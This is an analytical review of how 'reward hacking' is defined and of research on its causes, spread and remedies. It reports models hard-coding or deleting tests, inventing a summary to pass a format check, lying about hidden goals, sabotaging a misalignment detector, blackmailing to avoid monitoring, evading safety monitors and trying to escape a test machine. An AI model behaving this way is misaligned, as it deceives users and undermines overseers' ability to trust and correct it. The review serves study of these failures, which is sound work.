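One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. The correlation between speed and shorter commutes held only because the base policy never blocked the ramps, something human drivers hardly ever do.

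To apply this to the bug reports, suppose that half of the base policy's fixes score 3 and are worth 3, and the other half score 7 and are worth 7. Score and true value are perfectly correlated, and the average true value is 5. A model that always hard-codes the answers has a true value of 0, so it is reward hacking. Suppose another model fixes the bug properly in 80 percent of cases, always at the level of 7, and hard-codes the rest. Its average test score is 7.6 and its average true value is 5.6. Its true value is higher than the base policy's, so by this definition it isn't reward hacking, although it cheats on one task in five. It would count as reward hacking only if it cheated on more than two tasks in seven.

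This matters for language models, which often cheat on a minority of tasks and do useful work on the others. METR found reward hacking, in the broad sense, in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one of its sets of tasks. A model with that rate could easily be better on average than the model its developer started from. Laidlaw and colleagues judge a policy by its average performance, which is reasonable for a traffic controller. But people who complain that a model cheated usually mean a single act.

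*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, since it requires only that optimising the proxy leave people worse off than a reference policy would. But it takes no more account of what the system knows. A self-driving car that blocks a ramp unknowingly gets the same J as one that foresees the drivers' anger, because both produce the same traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues do consider a state of mind, but it is that of the designer, who usually imagines some normal range of behaviour when writing a reward.

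Their definition also depends more heavily on training, because it concerns a policy optimised for the proxy. So far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody trained o3 on the chess game that Palisade Research set up, so the definition can't be applied to o3's tampering there. One could use human players as the base policy and show that o3 did worse by those players' standards, but there would still be no policy optimised for the game's score.

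### A fault in training or an act in a transcript

Ariana Azarbal's *Confusion around the term reward hacking* addresses this gap by splitting the term in two. In misspecified-reward exploitation, a model earns high reward during training through behaviour that its developers would have preferred the reward function not to favour. Showing this requires the model, the reward it was trained on and some account of the reward the developers would have wanted. In task gaming, a model cheats or takes a shortcut on a task given in a prompt. Outsiders can identify this from a transcript, even if they don't know how the company trained the model.

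In one of Azarbal's examples of task gaming, taken from a dataset, a user asks for a haiku about nature and says it will be evaluated on syllable structure and the number of nature-related words. The answer consists of "tree" five times, then "sky river mountain river", then "leaf" five times. It has the right number of syllables and every word is about nature. In another example, METR asked o1-preview to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. After several failed attempts, o1-preview had the program copy an existing model and add random noise to its weights so that the copy would look trained.

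Azarbal thinks misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming share a name because each involves a proxy and an intention. In misspecified-reward exploitation, the intention is the developer's, and training pushes the model directly towards the proxy. In task gaming, the intention is the user's, and the proxy is a measure the model is aware of, such as a set of test cases, though the model may not have been trained on it. Both occurred in OpenAI's experiment with the reasoning model that learned to end programs before all the tests had run, because the model gamed its tasks and the training reward reinforced the gaming.

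A model can exploit its training reward without cheating on a task. Azarbal gives the example of a reward model that scores the word "genuinely" higher than its developers intended, so the language model overuses it. Sycophancy is another example, as is deception encouraged by a reward based on human feedback. She tentatively adds power-seeking, although many kinds of reward for outcomes might encourage it, whatever their details.

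Task gaming can also arise without a flawed reward. According to Azarbal, training can instil it even when every outcome label is correct, and so can training on documents about reward hacking. She also reports speculation that rewarding real solutions made frontier models persistent, which led them to cheat when honest methods failed. She herself guesses that a developer could increase task gaming by training a model to be eager to please, using only conversations that contain no task to game.

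Azarbal rejects the idea that every training process has an implicit reward, because it is unnatural and too broad to help. The idea would preserve a single category, since pretraining in effect rewards predicting the next token, and a model that picks up cheating from documents would then be exploiting a misspecified reward. Azarbal's objection seems right, because a model that learns from a document about cheating has predicted the text well, and it is hard to say what anyone misspecified.

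*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, takes the opposite approach and groups shortcuts, deception and manipulation of oversight under one term. It attributes them to a common process, in which developers compress a complicated goal into a simple reward, heavy optimisation amplifies the errors, and the model and its evaluator adapt to each other. On this account, small shortcuts learned in training can generalise into deception. That may well happen, but a transcript of cheating doesn't show whether the cheating arose this way. Azarbal's categories leave the question open until somebody has examined the training.

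Neither category distinguishes knowing from unknowing exploitation. Misspecified-reward exploitation requires no awareness, as the boat program shows. Task gaming, on Azarbal's fuller account, requires the model to know about the measure, but it doesn't require the model to know the intention behind it. A model could write the "tree" haiku because it thought the two criteria were everything the user wanted, or because it knew the user wanted a poem but expected the criteria to decide its score.

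### METR's footnote

When METR adopted the broad usage in a June 2025 footnote, it also pointed out that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. METR takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat for reward in training, and thinks the behavior carried over because the evaluations presumably resemble the training tasks.

That explanation is plausible, but METR had no access to o3's training, and Azarbal replied that METR's results did not fully support the claim. A model that had learned persistence from a well-designed reward could have produced the same transcripts.

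METR's view of the cause also affected what it counted as reward hacking. It included o3's attempts to read an answer file that did not exist, because the behaviour might have come from reward hacking in training. If that hypothesis is wrong, o3 was only looking for a file that it wrongly believed it had been given.

Another of METR's figures fits the idea of task gaming better than any claim about training. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST, METR's broader set of software tasks. The model, o3, had the same training in both cases. METR suggests that it may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, which made the function easier to get around and perhaps gave the model the idea. However, METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and that it ran the model with different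 supporting software on the two sets.

### Harry's unit tests

In *steve2152's Shortform*, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, objected to the broad usage after users began sharing examples of o3 lying and cheating. He defined reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning through strategies that whoever set up the reward didn't want. The examples came from ordinary use, where there is no such reward, except perhaps occasional user ratings, which he doubted had anything to do with the cheating.

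Byrnes accepted that o3 might have got some answers right by cheating during training, which would be reward hacking. But OpenAI might instead have used a cheat-proof training process that pushed o3 towards what he called "ruthless consequentialism", meaning a readiness to do whatever gets the result. That could then have led o3 to lie and cheat once people started using it, which would be just as bad but would not have involved reward hacking at any point.

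Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, replied that Anthropic had attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to write code for particular test cases to "reward hacking" during reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI had suggested something similar. Byrnes became more sympathetic to the claim that past reward hacking might *explain* o3's behaviour, but he still thought it wrong for a customer to say that o3 "reward-hacked by editing the unit tests".

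A third participant, Rauno Arike, thought that much of the trouble came from treating "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. He proposed using "reward hacking" only for training, and "specification gaming" wherever a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, whether that objective is given by a reward or a prompt. Byrnes answered with an imaginary customer, Harry, who writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." The model deletes the unit tests instead of fixing the code. Byrnes said that if Harry's words are the specification, the model has failed to meet it.

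Arike agreed. He would call deleting the tests specification gaming if Harry had asked the model to rewrite the code and get all the tests to pass, because deleting them would satisfy that request in an unintended way. If Harry asks only for debugging, deleting tests is just a failure to follow instructions. A request to get the tests to pass *without cheating* seemed borderline to him, because you would first have to decide what "don't cheat" implicitly rules out.

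A commenter called Kei gave the fullest defence of the broad usage, arguing that people commonly use both terms for unwanted behaviour that scores highly on an evaluation, whether or not the evaluation is part of training. Byrnes asked which objective a model scores highly on when it deletes a test during ordinary use. The objective can't be the customer's later opinion, since the customer didn't want cheating, or the text of the request, since deleting a test isn't debugging.

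In a later reply, Kei distinguished the goal from the proxy. In older experiments, the goal existed only in the researcher's head and the proxy was the reward. With language models, people try to write the goal into the prompt, and the proxy is whatever scores the result, which in an evaluation is the evaluator's scoring function. Kei imagined building a set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for a friend to train a model on. A model then gets a high score by doing something unwanted. Kei thought it would be odd to have to find out from the friend whether the score was used in training before one could say whether this was specification gaming.

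This answers part of Byrnes's objection. If "Don't cheat" belongs to the goal and the test results are the proxy, a model that cheats despite the ban does well on the proxy but badly on the goal, which is what specification gaming has always meant. Under that reading, Claude Sonnet 3.7's edit to the scikit-learn test qualifies as specification gaming, because ImpossibleBench scored whether the tests passed. If the prompt is the specification, the edit doesn't qualify, because it broke an explicit instruction. Byrnes and Kei could therefore agree about what happened and still disagree about the label, because "specification" can refer to either the request or the score.

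But Harry isn't running an evaluation. Kei conceded that the proxy is unclear when there is only a prompt, and admitted to using the terms somewhat loosely in such cases, for behaviour that would have scored well if someone had been scoring it. One could treat Harry's impression as the proxy, which a model would game by convincing him that the work is done. Kei accepted that, by this standard, a model that deletes tests without fooling anyone is not gaming a specification. Byrnes therefore seems to be right about Harry's case, where saying that o3 disobeyed and deleted the tests leaves nothing out.

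Another commenter in the thread suggested how training could encourage false claims without rewarding any recognisable cheat. Suppose a model gets 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including an admission that it doesn't know. If a bluff is right 5 percent of the time, bluffing scores 0.05 on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. The commenter quoted a test on problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, in which the reasoning models consistently claimed to have solved the problems even when they had not. Bluffing would be reward hacking in the narrow sense if the developers wanted the model to admit failure, but a user who later gets a confident wrong answer sees only the resulting habit and not the scoring that encouraged it.

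### Does "reward" suggest the wrong motive?

Alex Turner, a researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, objects to the word "reward" for a different reason. He thinks it leads readers to assume that the model seeks the reward. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reinforcement learning won't by default produce systems that primarily seek their reward signal. The reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, so Turner suggested calling it a "cognition-updater".

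When reports of models hacking rewards became common, people asked Turner whether they refuted his essay. He answered that Amodei and colleagues had used "reward hacking" for two different behaviours in 2016. In reward optimisation, an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. In specification gaming, an AI finds unintended ways to produce outputs that score highly, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. Turner thinks that nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming, which his essay was not about. He admits that the term misled him too, and that he had begun drafting a post conceding that his predictions were partly wrong.

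Turner separates the two behaviours by asking whether a system would choose to get reward without completing the task or to complete the task without getting reward. A reward optimiser reliably prefers the first. What a model writes about reward doesn't show whether it is a reward optimiser, because "to get higher reward, I should do X" has at least four readings. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from texts about AI, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

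As evidence, Turner cites the Anthropic experiment in which a model could rewrite its own reward code, and says that it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That is fewer than Anthropic's researchers reported, but tampering was very rare by either count. Rare tampering does not show that the model didn't care about reward, because it might have preferred to earn reward by ordinary means. Turner acknowledges that nobody has experimental data on reward optimisation without tampering.

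Several commenters doubted that the distinction is as clean as he makes it. One argued that o3 does seem to want to "solve the task", but that its idea of solving the task includes tampering with test code, which is closer to the reward than to what people intend. That would be reward optimisation in a weak sense. Another described a model that was asked to make a function run quickly and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This could be an attack on the mechanism that computes the score, or an unintended way of satisfying a request for a low number. Someone replied that the timer could be treated as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make overwriting it specification gaming. This is workable, but it depends on where one draws the boundary of the reward function, which Skalse and colleagues had also found imprecise.

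Others asked why the difference should matter in ordinary use, where there is no reward signal to overwrite. The reply was that developers would need to put much more effort into securing the reward function if a system truly optimised reward. A harsher critic says that Turner's argument covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of systems, and that language models do optimise reward. An addendum to the 2022 essay limits its argument to a family of training algorithms that includes PPO. Developers have used PPO widely on language models, so the limitation doesn't obviously exclude those models.

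Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, have since tested part of this. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure that, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a feature f, such as a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. The measure is how much more often the model shows f when the grader is the one who likes it:

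grader gap = rate of f (grader likes f, authority dislikes it) − rate of f (grader dislikes f, authority likes it)

If, for example, one copy used compact loops in 80 percent of its programs and the other in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Each copy has to choose between the grader and somebody else, so the gap can't come merely from the documents making compact loops more familiar.

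Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. In a separate demonstration, a late version answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, after also being shown a stray block of data in which a grader rewarded even numbers.

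These results weaken Azarbal's remark that nobody had yet observed reward seekers, at least for models in the middle of training. They do not refute Turner, whose published prediction concerns systems that try to influence the reward signal itself, and Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values approval from one that uses it as a means to something else. But "reward hacking" would apply fairly literally to either kind of model, even in a test that gives no reward, because the model's beliefs about what a grader would reward affect what it does. Azarbal had allowed for this, writing that if a model in training works out how it is rewarded and cares about that, exploiting the reward starts to resemble cheating on a task, except that the model has inferred the task for itself.

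Even in the broad usage, calling a behaviour reward hacking doesn't establish that the model was seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model may have learned to mark difficult tests as skipped, and do so out of habit without thinking about a grader. Another may think constantly about its grader and behave well because it expects approval for doing so. Højmark and colleagues found that the gap on compact loops averaged 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, against 33 for the unmodified model. Similar training changed Kimi K2.5's gap much less.

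The table applies these definitions, and Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 definition of specification gaming, to four cases: the boat program, a chatbot that learned from human ratings to flatter its users, the scikit-learn test that Claude edited during an evaluation, and the tests that Harry's model deleted. The answers in the flattery column depend on whose wishes count, since Byrnes says sycophancy is not reward hacking if the average user enjoys it. None of the six definitions requires the system to represent that its behaviour is unwanted.

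| Definition | Boat program | Flattering chatbot | Edited scikit-learn test | Harry's deleted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable proxy (Skalse and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if people would on reflection prefer the truth | Yes, with the test score as proxy | No verdict, because nothing scores the work |
| Worse than a base policy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Yes, compared with people who try to finish the race | Only if training left the chatbot worse overall | No verdict unless the model trained on such a score | No verdict |
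| Specification gaming (Krakovna and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, on the same condition about the truth | Yes if the score is the specification, no if the prompt is | No, because the model failed the request |
| Misspecified-reward exploitation (Azarbal) | Yes | Yes, if the developers didn't want flattery | Unknown without the training history | Unknown without the training history |
| Task gaming (Azarbal) | No, because nobody set a task in a prompt | No, unless it has worked out how it earns reward | Yes | Yes, with the unit tests as the measure |
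| Any cheating on a task (METR's convention) | Yes | Only if flattery counts as cheating | Yes | Yes |

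## Does knowing exploitation have different causes and effects?

Suppose two models write the same test-cheating program, one under a prompt that allows it and the other under a prompt that forbids it. The two cases are the same under a definition that compares only scores. But training might affect the models differently, because it strengthens whatever in the network led to the program. That could be a tendency to follow instructions in the first model and a tendency to override them in the second. Researchers can check this by rewarding the same exploit under prompts that describe it differently, then comparing how the resulting models behave on other tasks.

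### The same code, requested differently

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) summarises the finding that started this line of research. In 2025 Betley's group trained a language model on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The model later praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

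The same group also trained models on a version in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes. Only the user's messages differed, and the group found no emergent misalignment in these models.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues applied the idea to cheating by training models on demonstrations of reward hacking in harmless tasks. The misbehaviour again spread to other areas. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe the tasks as toy-like and unrealistic. The models also learned by copying demonstrations rather than by finding exploits and earning reward for them. Anthropic's 2024 reward-tampering experiment did use reinforcement learning, but its model tampered very rarely.

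### Permission and prohibition in training

The central test came from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its reward, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as considering harmful goals, cooperating with imagined bad actors and pretending to be aligned. In one example, when asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and should hide this, then lied that it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

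The researchers also varied the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before each task. In some versions they strictly warned the model against reward hacking, and in others they told it that hacking was allowed. Models trained with the warnings became far more misaligned than models trained with permission. Inoculation prompting is the practice of telling a model during training that an exploit is acceptable, so that learning the exploit leads to less misconduct of other kinds.

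Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the test outside Anthropic and published their set-up. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The system prompt hinted at both methods. Models that learned to hack did so almost every time by the end of training.

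Jose and Stastny then measured misconduct unrelated to tests. An automated auditor held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and scored them on eight dimensions. In a separate scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from adopting a system that would monitor the model. In another, the model worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for a legal violation, which would lead the firm to expand its role. The overall score averages these ten results, and a higher score means more misconduct.

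Across five training runs in which the prompt gave no permission to hack, the models' misconduct scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. When the training prompt added that reward hacking was "considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still learned to hack, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to. Training on a version of the environment with the loopholes closed also kept misconduct low.

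These comparisons are informative because the loopholes and the rewarded programs stay the same while the prompt changes. If misconduct spread simply because the reward was flawed, or because the model had practised writing deceptive code, an extra line in the prompt shouldn't matter much. A natural explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions learns something about the kind of assistant it is, and then draws on descriptions in its training text of how such characters behave. When the prompt permits the cheat, the same program is just a way of following instructions. Inoculation could not have been used on the boat program, because it had no way to process a description of what it was doing.

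However, Jose and Stastny report that another outside replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. It is unclear whether the choice of models or the training explains the different result.

### Is it the meaning or just the prompt?

Even where inoculation works, it may do so for a simpler reason than changing what the exploit means to the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning on examples that taught both a useful skill and a bad habit, such as solving programming problems while cheating on the tests. When they added an instruction to cheat to every training prompt, models learned much less of the habit but still learned most of the skill. They think that a model that already cheats when told to does not need to learn cheating as a general habit.

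A simplified calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that a model cheats on a given prompt, and write p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is an adjustable number that favours cheating. Training on an example of cheating tries to raise log p, and the strength of its pull on z is:

d(log p)/dz = 1 − p

To use invented numbers, if the model cheats 5 percent of the time under an ordinary prompt, the pull is 0.95. If an instruction to cheat raises that rate to 90 percent before training starts, the pull is only 0.1. A prompt that forbids cheating lowers the starting rate, which leaves training with more to change. This account therefore predicts that training will alter a model most when the prompt forbids cheating and least when it permits cheating. That matches the order MacDiarmid and colleagues found, and the prediction does not depend on the model regarding anything as wrong.

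Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which made the original model misbehave more also tended to inoculate better. But they measured how far the bad habit itself carried over to ordinary prompts, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues measured its spread to lying and sabotage. The pattern also had an exception in a base model, which had no training in following instructions. Some prompts inoculated it well even though they hadn't made it cheat. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a prompt that makes cheating acceptable without making it more frequent, and these prompts come close.

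*Conditional misalignment* raises a more serious problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on three sets of bad examples: insecure code, answers in the character of Hitler, and obvious lies. Inoculation prompts prevented misbehaviour on standard questions, but it returned when prompts resembled the inoculation prompt, even if they were harmless or had the opposite meaning. A model that had learned when lying was acceptable shouldn't start lying after a similar-looking prompt with the opposite meaning. The models seem partly to have learned to behave badly after prompts with a certain form.

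The educational version of the insecure-code experiment had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 had looked safe after that training, but became significantly misaligned when test questions included cues from the training prompts. Misbehaviour was rarer but still occurred when models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably involves both, so its models may depend less on prompt wording than most models in this study.

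### A belief that did not protect

If a model's understanding of an exploit determines how far misconduct spreads, changing that understanding before training begins should affect the spread. Jose and Stastny tried this in their main experiment. They trained a model on ordinary text and about 56,000 generated documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, kept to this view when challenged in debate, and rated its own cheating programs more highly. By other researchers' measures, it believed that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour.

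It then went through the same reinforcement learning, with no permission in the prompt, and became more misaligned than the models without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, above all five of the earlier runs. By chance alone, the four highest of the nine scores would all fall in this group about 0.8 percent of the time (1 in 126). Adding the permissive prompt still reduced misconduct in these models, although one version of the prompt worked unreliably.

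Jose and Stastny think that the documents strengthened an association the model already had between reward hacking and misalignment. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical positions that the model had not previously connected with it, and the model adopted those positions after learning to hack. So documents could add a new association, but they apparently couldn't remove an old one, even when the model's answers suggested that they had.

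This result supports the idea that what a model associates with an exploit affects what it learns from training on it, but it also casts doubt on the easiest way to identify those associations, which is to ask the model. A model may say it approves of reward hacking and still generalise from it as if it were misconduct. o3's answers to METR's questions showed that it could recognise an exploit as unwanted, so we can't use them to predict how training on that exploit would change it.

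Emergent misalignment also doesn't require a model to break a known rule. Jose and Stastny cite work in which it appeared after training on aesthetic preferences, and unusual taste doesn't break any rule. The associations behind it may be looser than "this is forbidden", and a model might have them without knowingly exploiting anything.

### Flaws in real training environments

Most of these experiments use falsified tests, invented examples or hints, so they leave open whether training in a company's own environments has the same effect without them. Anthropic published evidence on this on 31 August 2026. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real reinforcement learning environments, chosen because models had hacked them or could. In simulations, the model then tried to escape from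 its isolated test machine, attack internal systems and outside infrastructure, and alter its own reward function. It also evaded safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as dangerously.

Anthropic concluded that a substantial amount of reward hacking in training can make a model more willing to take long series of potentially harmful steps to complete a task. This matters more than sabotage in a made-up scenario because it concerns the kind of work companies now give to agents. However, the researchers deliberately used a high concentration of faulty environments in training. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, rightly stressed that they built the study to investigate this behaviour and that it doesn't show ordinary agents looking for ways to cheat.

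The experiment also doesn't isolate the role of understanding. The model may have recognised the exploits as cheating in some of the 80 environments and mistaken them for ordinary solutions in others. Comparing these two groups would directly test whether the model's understanding matters. If it does, exploits mistaken for ordinary solutions should produce less misconduct than equally well-rewarded exploits that the model recognised as cheating.

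### What makes a finished model exploit a flaw

So far the evidence has been about what follows when training rewards an exploit. A separate question is why a finished model exploits a task that it has never seen. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built the broadest public set of tests for this, with eight settings:

| Setting | How a model can game it |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withhold the rating link from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones |
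| Data entry | Invent an answer for a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Advise the user to ignore an email recommending a better email assistant |
| Sales | Reach a quota by recording an invalid sale, such as another person's |
| Easy programming problems | Write code that passes every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Hard programming problems | The same, with harder problems |
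| Multiple choice with the scoring revealed | Pick a wrong answer after reading that the grader favours it |
| Multiple choice between two actions | Pick a misaligned action after reading that it brings a high reward |

In one run of the data-entry task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it was meant to summarise was missing. It read the scoring code, saw that the code checked only the format of its answer, and made up a summary in that format. Every leading model the researchers tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

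The settings measure different kinds of awareness. A model that invents a summary can see that the file is missing, whereas one that picks the answer a grader favours could reasonably interpret the prompt as a request for that answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some settings may contain ambiguities they did not notice, but point out that in most settings, at least one model had a low exploit rate, which suggests that the intended behaviour was clear enough to follow.

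To find out what reinforcement learning contributes, they compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model came from the first through additional training in reasoning, largely on problems with answers that a program can check:

- DeepSeek V3 and R1
- Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2
- Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B
- two versions of OLMo 3 32B Think

In every pair, the second model exploited the settings more often than the first, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. A 170 percent increase would raise a rate of 10 percent to 27 percent. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, where the first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models. The next smallest was 56 percent.

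Rates rose by an average of 301 percent, or about fourfold, in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others. That fits with how heavily training in reasoning relies on coding exercises. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training of the leading models, so they say they can't tell whether it rewarded similar exploits or only taught a style of reasoning that leads to them. Greater ability also accounts for some of the rise, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on complicated tasks, such as data entry, to have a chance to cheat.

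The reasoning-trained models also wrote more often about facts that make an exploit possible, for example that they could score well without knowing what the task was. This looks like a shift towards knowing exploitation, but the researchers note that the earlier models may have considered the same facts without writing them down.

### Reflex and deliberation

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much the same model could reason. They expected more reasoning to reduce cheating if exploits are something like reflexes and models otherwise reason with good aims, because the model would have a chance to reconsider. They expected it to increase cheating if models work out their exploits deliberately.

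The results fit neither idea completely. All six models in the comparison cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, which favours deliberation as the explanation. For Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, high effort meant up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning and low effort meant 2,480. But the uncertainty ranges for high and low effort overlapped for three models, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. In the sales setting, the Claude models recorded invalid sales less often when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded them more often.

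The two Claude models also had their highest rates, or tied for their highest, when they did no written reasoning, so at least some exploits don't depend on a written plan. A little reasoning might stop some of these exploits, while more might reveal new opportunities for exploits. The researchers suggest another possibility, that models treat having no reasoning as qualitatively different from having a little.

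A model that exploits a flaw by reflex may still do so knowingly. A network processes the whole prompt before it produces its first word, so it could represent an act as unwanted without writing any reasoning. A model may also reason at length about how to pass a test without considering whether anyone would object. The reasoning-effort experiment therefore shows whether written deliberation changes conduct, but not whether the model represents what people want.

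Whether a learned exploit becomes a habit also seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Researchers at the non-profit AI laboratory trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models became significantly better at the new exploits only when the researchers explicitly asked them to hack, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models improved whether or not they were asked. The training seems to have taught both families how to use new exploits, but to have made only the GPT-OSS models more inclined to use them unprompted.

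Language models can even pick up such an inclination from reading. In preliminary work for *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to hack but didn't demonstrate any hacks. The models then hacked more or less often, depending on the documents. The early programs couldn't have been influenced this way, because they couldn't understand a description of the behaviour.

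### Repairing the task

For the early programs, the remedy was to fix whatever they had exploited. After Feldt closed the loophole in his aircraft simulator, new programs could evolve without any trace of it. Fixing the flaw works for language models too, regardless of what the model understands. But a language model that has already learned from a flaw carries what it learned into other tasks, so fixing the environment afterwards isn't enough.

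ITmedia reports that Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and discarded three days of training. In April, the company froze changes to its production training environments for about a month while it reviewed them. It found reward hacking, broken tasks, incorrect settings or other problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use.

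In its later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found no single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common across successive production models. It hypothesizes that updated training environments are responsible. It also expects that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning will get harder.

Current models differ so much in how often they reward hack that training choices must matter a great deal. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in the broad sense, in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures don't show which remedies each company used.

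### Changing what training teaches

Since developers can't find every flaw, some researchers try to limit what a model learns from those that remain. Inoculation prompting is the simplest method, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses it. Azarbal, who distinguished task gaming from exploiting a misspecified reward, has worked on a related method called recontextualization. Wichers and colleagues cite work by Azarbal's group as evidence that using inoculation prompts during reinforcement learning can reduce reward hacking.

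However, a developer has to know in advance which behaviour to inoculate against. Wichers and colleagues also found that the method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and sometimes became less effective with longer training. Jose and Stastny add that giving a model permission to hack can make it learn to hack faster.

Training a model on good behaviour afterwards can leave it misaligned in some settings even when it behaves well in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training with human feedback made their model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned in programming tasks. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code.

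Mixing good and bad examples had a similar effect. In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who tested only general questions would have thought the model was safe.

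Penalising a model whenever a monitor detects cheating can teach it to cheat undetected, as OpenAI found. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT, which lets the model learn from detected cheating but confines that learning to parameters developers can remove. GRAFT adds two sets of adjustable parameters to the model, RETAIN and FORGET. Attempts that the monitor flags change only FORGET, while other attempts change both. After training, the developers delete FORGET.

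In their experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed. The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), gives an explanation similar to the one for inoculation prompting. If FORGET has already made undetected kinds of cheating likely, another example of them leaves little for RETAIN to learn. But the paper concludes that this explanation is incomplete, because GRAFT worked better than a fixed set of parameters that served the same inoculating purpose.

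GRAFT separates learning by where it is stored, so it doesn't depend on how the model views cheating. In principle, it could also apply to unaware exploitation, provided that a monitor can recognise some of it. So far it has been tried only on small models with simple monitors. It can fail to remove cheating, and deleting FORGET can also remove useful things the model learned from honest attempts.

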